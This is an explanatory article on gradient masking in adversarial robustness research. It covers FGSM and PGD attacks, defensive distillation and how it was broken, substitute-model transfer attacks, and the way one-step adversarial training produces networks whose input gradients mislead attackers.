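# Gradient masking in adversarial robustness: how trained networks come to hide their gradients from attacks

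## Adversarial examples, input gradients, and what it means to mask them

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning model's gradients do not lead an attacker to inputs that the model gets wrong, although such inputs exist. The term is used in the study of adversarial robustness, which examines how models behave when someone chooses their inputs to cause mistakes. Most of that research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that turn an image's pixel values into a score for each of several classes. Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it and counting how often it fails, and most of their attacks follow gradients. A model with masked gradients therefore does well in these tests but remains easy to fool by other means. Some designers of defences have built masking in, often without noticing, and some networks develop it during training.

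### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a panda photograph by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image file, and the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. Because the attacker acts after training has ended, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, separate from attacks that tamper with training data.

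Testing a claim of robustness requires a definition of "slightly", which a threat model provides. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The capability is usually a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by 0.1, −0.2 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is the largest absolute change to any pixel, 0.2. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.04) or about 0.22, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, 0.3. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. For small colour images, researchers often set ε to 8/255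 of the pixel range, about 0.031.

Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. For example, someone trying to get malware past a filter needs a file that still works, but it doesn't have to resemble the original. The researchers still defend the budgets because a precise definition makes a claim testable, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

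A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Evaluations of defences normally assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. Two kinds of attack don't need the target model's gradients. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model and applies them to another, which works because different models often misclassify the same examples. A gradient-free attack tries changes to the input and uses only the model's outputs, either its scores or its final decisions, to see which changes help. White-box attackers can use both of these too.

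### The input gradient and the attacks that follow it

A network computes its scores from an input x using parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

One can differentiate this loss with respect to the input or the parameters, and the two gradients are easy to confuse. The input gradient, ∂L/∂x, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises, with the weights held fixed. Attackers use it to change the image so that the loss increases. The parameter gradient, ∂L/∂θ, has one entry per weight, with the image held fixed, and training uses it to change the weights so that the loss decreases. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) uses "gradients" to mean input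 gradients. Gradient masking is a defect of the input gradient only, so a network can have a useless input gradient and still have a parameter gradient that works well for training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient.

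A classifier with three inputs, weights w = (2, −3, 1) and zero bias computes z = w·x and predicts class +1 if z is positive and class −1 if z is negative. The input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) belongs to class +1 (y = +1), and the classifier gets it right because z = 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5. With the logistic loss, L = log(1 + exp(−y·z)), the input gradient is −0.378 times w, or (−0.755, 1.133, −0.378). The gradient's signs are (−, +, −), so FGSM with ε = 0.1 yields x′ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Now z = 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the classifier wrongly predicts class −1.

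The value of z fell by 0.6, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. No other change within the budget lowers z as far, so FGSM finds the best attack on a linear classifier. Of the eight ways to move all three inputs by 0.1, this is the only one that flips the answer. An attacker without the gradient would have to find it by trial and error, and an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ such combinations. The drop in z from the right combination grows in proportion to n, since every pixel contributes a little. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main reason adversarial examples exist. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of their linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

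The parameter gradient at the same point differs from the input gradient. For the three weights, it is −0.378 times x, or (−0.227, −0.113, −0.076). A training step would move against this gradient, raising all three weights slightly.

A deep network is only roughly linear near an input, so a single large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

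xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂x at xₜ) )

The operation Π returns the result to the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ budget, it resets any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from a random point in that region and, on the MNIST handwritten digits, ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

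Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so it depends on the attack used. A single digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues scored 98.8% on unaltered images, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts from different random points. A stronger attack can lower the figure further, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

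### ReLU units

A network's gradient can be zero at an input even when a larger change to that input would change the output. One cause is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a component of many networks. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise: max(0, w·x + b). With one input, a weight of 5 and a bias of −2, the output stays at zero until the input passes 0.4. At an input of 0.3, a tiny change in either direction leaves the output at zero, so the derivative is zero. An attacker relying on that derivative can't tell that raising the input to 0.5 would produce an output of 0.5. The derivatives with respect to the weight and bias are also zero at 0.3, so training on that input doesn't change the unit. A unit whose negative bias outweighs its weighted input, keeping its output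 at zero, acts as a thresholding filter.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples generated against the current model. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as one expression:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The term inside the brackets is the loss on one image after an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ. Training adjusts the weights to keep this loss small on average over images and labels, which is what E denotes. If this average reached zero, no permitted change could fool the model on those data.

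In each training step, the trainer follows the input gradient to build a perturbed image, then holds that image fixed, computes the parameter gradient on it and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the perturbed image is the true worst case and the loss is smooth. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss in their experiments still fell steadily.

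However, the guarantee in the formula applies only to the true maximum, which is usually infeasible to compute for ordinary networks. FGSM and PGD estimate it. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that gradient-based search gives a lower bound on the maximum, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the one the search finds, and possibly much worse. Training therefore minimises the loss on the attack's output, which can be small either because the network classifies every permitted input correctly or because its weights cause the attack to return harmless images.

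### An undefended, a robust and a masked model

Gomes illustrates the difference with a point, an arrow for the gradient, and a line for the decision boundary, beyond which the model gives a different answer. In an undefended model, the boundary is close to the point and the arrow points across it. In a robust model, the boundary has moved beyond the attacker's budget. In a masked model, the boundary is where it was in the undefended model, and only the arrow's direction has changed.

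His measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, include a clear example of each. The table gives accuracy in percent, and every attack uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack, the strongest attack he ran, gives the closest available estimate of true robustness.

| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust (trained on PGD examples, ε = 8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
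| Masked (trained on FGSM examples, ε = 16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Anyone who tested with FGSM alone would have ranked the masked network far above the robust one. The masked network even scored better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction. For undefended networks, the loss climbs quickly and stays high, and for robust ones it climbs much less. For masked networks, it rises sharply near the image and then drops, so a full-sized step lands beyond the peak, where the loss is low.

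A masked network's gradient need not be small. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues measured a masked network whose input gradient was larger on average than that of its undefended counterpart. Small gradients can also mask a network, as the three-input classifier shows when its weights are multiplied by 1,000. Every answer stays the same, and the change found above still flips the class. But z is now 500, the loss is about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, and every entry of its gradient is smaller in magnitude than 10⁻²¹³. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss and the gradient entries to zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this kind of failure in networks trained on voting data, whose outputs were often so confident that the attack received gradients of exactly zero.

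Definitions of gradient masking vary with the case being studied. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrong in direction. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses a single criterion, whether the local gradient usefully aligns with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. This alignment is a matter of degree, and Mądry and colleagues found some adversarial changes that ran against the gradient even in networks that nobody suspects of masking. Gomes argues for measuring the extent of masking instead of treating it as present or absent.

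### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that it found no adversarial examples with the settings used. There may be none, or the attack may have been unable to find them, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

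OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) separates the causes with a thought experiment in which a classifier that used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to push. But the model still labels the same images as cats, and the attacker can train a second model that does have a gradient, compute adversarial examples on it and use them against the first. An attack designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works, is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without one to be of very limited use.

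### Designed masking and learned masking

Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows necessarily from how a defence is built. For example, a defence might round pixel values before classification, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The designers of such defences may not have intended to mask gradients, and many believed they had achieved real robustness. An evaluator can find the component responsible for the masking and design an attack that bypasses it.

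Learned masking has no such component. The architecture is ordinary, the training procedure looks sound, and the weights alone make the input gradient misleading. Gomes finds this troubling because a defence may come to rely on masking even when its designers do their best to avoid it.

Researchers describe learned masking as if it were deliberate. Tramèr and colleagues write that a model "learns to generate weak perturbations", and OpenAI calls masking a defence that learning algorithms can "invent". These phrases, and others such as "learns to manipulate the attack", describe the behaviour that training selects. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the latest perturbed images. When the attack returns harmless images, the loss is already low, so the updates are small and the weights stay roughly where they are. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues noted,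 the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the parameter gradient carries no information about how a change in the weights would alter the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. The comparison requires no intention on the network's part, only a difference between the loss that training minimises and the robustness that the trainer wanted.

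## 2015–2017: Defensive distillation and the first diagnosis of gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a way of training a classifier so that small changes to an image have little effect on its output. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that distilled networks resist attack no better than ordinary ones. The adversarial examples still existed, but distillation had shrunk the input gradient so much that existing attacks could no longer use it.

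### How defensive distillation works

Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Distillation adds a constant T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An ordinary softmax has temperature T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007 at T = 1, but 0.512 and 0.488 at T = 100. The class with the larger logit has the higher probability at any temperature.

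Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
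3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Return the temperature to 1 and put the second network to use.

The researchers expected soft labels to keep the second network from fitting its training images too tightly. They also argued that large input gradients make attacks easy, because a small change to the image then causes a large change in the output. Their analysis showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the softmax outputs less sensitive to every pixel. The last step removes the high temperature, but they believed the weights would preserve the low sensitivity. They acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

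They tested the networks with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses a network's derivatives to choose a few pixels and changes each one drastically. The attack could alter up to 112 values per image, about a seventh of the 784 pixels in a digit image. The researchers took 100 images from each dataset and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

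| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| T = 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| T = 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| T = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| T = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the share of a digit's pixels an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20. But they based this estimate on the changes JSMA made, so a less effective attack would also produce a higher figure.

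Papernot and colleagues also measured the network's gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, 8 images had an average gradient magnitude below 10⁻⁴⁰. With distillation at T = 100, 7,908 did. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother and more robust, and they saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to exploit it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also held up against FGSM.

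### Why the gradient vanishes

The usual training loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes at T = 1, p depends only on the gap g between the correct logit and the wrong one, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is

∂L/∂z = p − 1 = −1 / (1 + exp(g))

A gap of 5 gives about −0.0067, which is small but usable. A gap of 500 gives about −7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, as it did for the three-input classifier with weights 1,000 times larger. The input gradient is this factor multiplied by the rate at which each pixel changes the gap. When the factor rounds to zero, the gradient is zero too, even though those rates may contain everything an attacker needs.

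Training at a high temperature produces large gaps between the logits. At T = 100, the softmax receives the logits divided by 100, so a network needs a gap of 500 instead of 5 to give the correct class a probability of 0.993. During training, this division keeps the softmax responsive to the logits, so the parameter gradient stays informative. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax receives the large logits undivided and saturates, meaning its outputs are so close to 1 and 0 that they barely respond to changes in the logits.

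On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Training enlarges the logits to compensate for a higher temperature, whereas the earlier analysis had held them fixed.

Returning the temperature to 1 can't remove any adversarial examples. Dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the network gives every image the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100, and only the gradient changes. Any real gain in robustness would have to come from training on soft labels, and measuring that gain requires an attack that saturation doesn't stop.

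### How Carlini and Wagner restored the attack

Papernot's team had attacked distilled networks by running JSMA on the softmax outputs, whose gradients vanish. The original form of JSMA avoids this problem by using the logits, but Carlini and Wagner found that it still fails because it gives equal weight to changes in every logit. If changing a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA does not select that pixel, even though the least likely class would still have a probability of almost zero. Distillation enlarges the logits, which also enlarges these irrelevant differences.

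They fixed the attack by dividing the logits by T, applying the softmax and differentiating the result, which undoes the last step of distillation for the attacker's purposes. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. At T = 100, the modified attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The researchers said this comparison wasn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so it doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker.

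A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, dropped the softmax from the attack altogether. Their method looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

Here t is the class the attacker wants, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, f is positive while another class has a larger logit than t, and reaches zero when the target logit equals the largest of the others. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. In the two-class example, the derivative of f with respect to the target logit is −1 whether the gap between the logits is 5 or 500, so saturation does not affect it.

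The choice of objective mattered even for undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, and cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, performed worst. Its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large near the end.

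The new attacks succeeded against distilled networks on every image under the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms, the last of which counts the pixels changed. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
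| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. It may have had a modest real effect on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes their attacks made to fool the network were about 80% larger after distillation. But the average ℓ∞ change for the distilled network was 0.023, which is below the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

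The temperature results give stronger evidence that the reported gains came from masking. When the pair reran JSMA at temperatures from 1 to 100, its success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, as the original study had reported. But when they ran their own ℓ2 attack on MNIST, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, so adversarial examples stayed about as close at higher temperatures.

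They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradient, by building adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them. Raising κ makes the attack continue until the source network is highly confident in the wrong class, and such examples transfer better. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all examples transferred at κ = 20. Transferring every example to a distilled network took κ = 40.

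Dividing the logits by T should also have repaired FGSM, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that TGSM, a much simpler attack than theirs, also gets past distillation.

Research on text classifiers is consistent with the masking explanation. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested distillation against an attack that uses the gradient only to estimate how important each word is and never adds it to the input. Distillation increased robustness to this attack only slightly.

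### The substitute-model attack and the origin of the term

Papernot, Jha and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The version published in 2017 applies the term to defences that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". The paper's example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. An attacker can't differentiate this classifier, but adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version often fool the original.

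Papernot and colleagues argued that all such defences share a flaw, since an attacker can discover the sensitive directions without reading them from the defended model. Their attacker can only send images to a target and read the label that comes back. The attack trains a substitute, a smooth copy of the target:

1. Collect a few typical inputs and choose an architecture that suits the task.
2. Query the target for a label for each input, and train the substitute on the answers.
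3. For every input x, create another at x + λ · sign(∂F_c/∂x), where F_c is the substitute's output for the class c that the target assigned and λ is a step size such as 0.1.
4. Label the enlarged set, retrain the substitute, and repeat for several rounds.
5. Run FGSM on the substitute and send the resulting images to the target.

The third step doubles the set each round by adding inputs in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly. The target's labels for these inputs help locate its decision boundary. The researchers had first tried random noise as queries, but substitutes trained on it failed to learn.

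They tested the attack on a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained for them without revealing its architecture or weights. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, they built a substitute with 81.20% accuracy, compared with the target's 94.97%. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on the substitute. A second substitute, built from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67.00% accuracy. Even so, 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the target, which shows that a substitute can supply useful gradients even if it classifies poorly.

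Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples after 800 queries each. Both attacks used a logistic regression, a linear model, as the substitute. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of model, including decision trees. The attacker can limit queries by enlarging the substitute's training set from a random sample of its inputs instead of all of them. Papernot and colleagues calculated that this reduces the queries needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

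None of the hosted services used distillation, so the researchers trained distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM examples computed directly on these networks failed to fool them, but examples computed on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every temperature. The researchers suggested that distillation reduces gradients close to the training images, while the substitute still has them.

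They ran the same comparison on networks they had adversarially trained with FGSM. The table gives the percentage of examples that fooled the defended network.

| ε in training | ε in attack | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12 | 38.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29 | 71.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56 | 10.30 |

An attacker with full access can also train a substitute, so a direct attack that does worse than a transferred one has missed adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size. Against the network trained at ε = 0.15, the direct attack does clearly worse than the transferred one at both attack sizes. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against very small changes masks gradients, while training against larger ones gives real protection. The evidence for real protection is weak, because every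 attack in the table takes a single step.

### What researchers believed in 2017

*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, by Goodfellow and Papernot, explains gradient masking with the same example as OpenAI's post, a classifier that outputs only a label. This classifier has no useful gradient, but adversarial examples still fool it. A distilled network comes close to this case, since a gap of 500 between its logits makes its stored probabilities exactly 1 and 0. However, a white-box attacker can still read the logits inside the network.

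By the end of 2017, researchers had defeated distillation using repaired gradients, transferred examples, and labels alone. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final decision and broke distilled networks on which FGSM failed. The paper also describes a second defence with vanishing gradients, the saturated sigmoid network. A sigmoid unit maps its input to a value between 0 and 1 and is almost flat at both ends. An extra term in the network's training loss pushes its units into these flat parts.

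But researchers had not given up on distillation. In February 2017, OpenAI still listed it as one of only two methods that had provided a significant defence, but warned that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both. That May, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method, partly because of gradient masking, and proposed a revised version. The paper used results from black-box attacks with substitute models as evidence that the revision suffered less from masking.

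Carlini and Wagner asked designers of new defences to test against a strong attack, starting with their ℓ2 method, and to show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model do not transfer. Adversarial training was the other method on OpenAI's list. Goodfellow and Papernot noted that designers usually trained on one-step attacks, which take little compute, and that the resulting networks resisted new one-step examples but usually failed against iterative ones.

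## 2016–2018: Networks trained on one-step attacks learn to weaken the attack

One-step adversarial training produced the first clear case of learned masking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used this method to train Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under a one-step attack, the resulting network classified 73.9% of images correctly, compared with 29.5% for a network trained without adversarial examples. Six months later, Tramèr and colleagues showed that this figure greatly overstated the network's robustness. Training had changed the input gradient so that following it produced weaker attacks, and one-step examples computed on other networks fooled the trained network more often than examples computed on the network itself.

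### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues replaced half the images in every training batch with adversarial examples. Instead of FGSM they mostly used a variant called Step-LL, which moves the image towards y_LL, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∂L(θ, x, y_LL)/∂x)

This attack doesn't need the correct label. The researchers chose ε, the size of the change, at random for each image, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to changes of that size.

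The table gives accuracy in percent with ε = 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The iterative attacks take 20 steps of one pixel level each.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Step-LL | 29.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 25.9 | 23.2 |
| Iterative Step-LL | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Kurakin and colleagues reported that one-step training gave no protection against iterative attacks, but they still expected it to help against attackers who can't see the network. Between two copies of Inception v3, 56–58% of successful FGSM examples transferred, compared with only 13–15% of iterative Step-LL examples. An attacker who had to rely on transfer would therefore do best with one-step examples, which the trained network seemed to resist. This reasoning holds only if a network that withstands one-step examples computed on itself also withstands those computed on other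 networks.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

One-step training replaces the true worst case in the adversarial training objective with the output of a single gradient step. With FGSM, the objective becomes

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ], where x_FGSM is the image that FGSM returns

Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can minimise this in at least two very different ways. A robust solution has a low loss everywhere in the permitted region:

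L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

The other solution, which they called a degenerate global minimum, has a low loss at the point FGSM chooses and a high loss somewhere else:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

FGSM treats the loss as a straight line near the image. At a degenerate minimum the loss curves so sharply that this approximation fails, and the attack returns an image that is easy to classify.

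The degenerate solution exists because the weights determine both the loss on the perturbed image and which perturbation the attack produces. This double role is why the problem is compared to reward hacking. The argument establishes only that such solutions exist, so experiments are needed to determine whether training reaches them.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image has one pixel, an attacker may change it by any δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

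L(δ) = 1 + δ − aδ³

where a is a weight that starts at zero. The loss is then the straight line 1 + δ. Its slope at δ = 0 is +1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1 and finds the true maximum, 2.

Training now lowers the loss at the point FGSM found. At δ = 1 the loss is 2 − a, and its derivative with respect to a is −1, so every training step raises a. The slope at δ = 0 stays at +1 whatever the value of a, which means FGSM keeps returning δ = 1. Training stops at a = 2, where the loss at that point reaches zero. The loss function is now 1 + δ − 2δ³:

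| δ | −1 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.27 | 0 |

The maximum is 2 again, but it is now at δ = −1, opposite to the direction the gradient gives. During training, the worst-case loss fell to 1.33 (at a = 1.33) and then rose back to 2, while the loss under FGSM fell steadily from 2 to 0. A trainer who monitored only the FGSM loss would have seen only improvement. The parameter gradient worked as intended, reducing the training loss at every step.

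An attack of many small steps does better than FGSM here, but it can still fail. Starting from δ = 0, it climbs to δ = 0.41, where the slope is zero, and stops with a loss of 1.27. It reaches δ = −1 only if it starts below −0.41, where the loss increases as δ decreases. A uniformly random start falls in that range about 30% of the time, and at least one of ten random starts does so about 97% of the time. PGD uses random starts and restarts for this reason, though the percentages don't carry over to real images, which have thousands of dimensions.

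Random starts also reduce how much masking lowers the training loss. If the trainer had used small steps from a random start, the average loss at a = 2 would have been about 1.49 instead of 0, and about three in ten updates would have lowered the loss at δ = −1.

### Attacks that raise accuracy, and label leaking

In the example, FGSM lowers the loss from 1 to 0, so the attack makes the image easier to classify. The same happened on ImageNet when Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM instead of Step-LL. The network's accuracy was 76.6% on unaltered images, but 86.2% under FGSM with ε = 2 and 88.7% with ε = 8. The masked CIFAR-10 network that Gomes measured had an accuracy of 71.0% on unaltered images and 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255, the size used in training.

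Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. They defined a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies one built without it. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient and changes the input in a simple, predictable way, so they believed a network could learn to recognise the change and recover the label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't need the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. They advised evaluators to use the network's predicted label instead of the true one.

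They then went back to the adversarially trained digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found leaking there too. At ε = 0.3, it affected 79 of 10,000 test images. The attack succeeded on far more images than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation. It reports the same rise in accuracy for attacks that never used the true label, and suggests instead that the one-step direction lowers the loss over a range of small ε. The one-dimensional example behaves this way, although it contains no pattern for a network to recognise.

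Experiments on MNIST by Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that leaking does not fully explain the problem. They trained with the predicted label to rule it out, then compared the loss from FGSM with that from a strong iterative attack. In one architecture, FGSM reached 17% of the iterative attack's loss after ordinary training and 0% after one-step training. In another, the share fell from 25% to 0%. Leaking may well have inflated the FGSM results on ImageNet, but masking can develop without it.

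Accuracy that rises under attack is therefore a reliable sign that the attack is defective, but networks with masked gradients don't always show it. The ImageNet network trained on Step-LL was less accurate under attack than on unaltered images, as a robust network would be, but its gradient was still misleading.

### Training on one step or on many

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images, on FGSM examples and on seven-step PGD examples, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy in percent, then the loss on the images used for training.

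| Training images | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 | 0.0037 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0056 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 0.0218 |

The PGD-trained network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack and 50.0% accurate under the seven-step attack used in training. The FGSM-trained network was much more accurate than this under FGSM, but its accuracy fell to zero under PGD.

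The training losses help to explain why one-step training produces masked networks. The FGSM-trained network had no robustness, yet its training loss was about a quarter of the PGD-trained network's. The gap was much larger in a narrower network, where the loss was 0.0115 with FGSM and 1.11 with PGD, because the small network could fit FGSM examples easily but had trouble fitting PGD examples at all.

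Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting. They argued that FGSM produces a very restricted set of adversarial examples, and that the network fits those without becoming robust to others. They added that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, so training on FGSM is reasonable in those cases.

Results from Gomes suggest that FGSM training can produce different outcomes even between runs with the same budget. One CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM at 8/255 kept 26.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 27.5% of a network trained on PGD. Another scored 73.0% under FGSM but 0.0% under AutoAttack. Researchers later called this kind of collapse catastrophic overfitting. The two networks closely match the two solutions that Tramèr and colleagues had described, and the training objective alone didn't determine which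 one a run would reach.

### Evidence that training weakened the gradient

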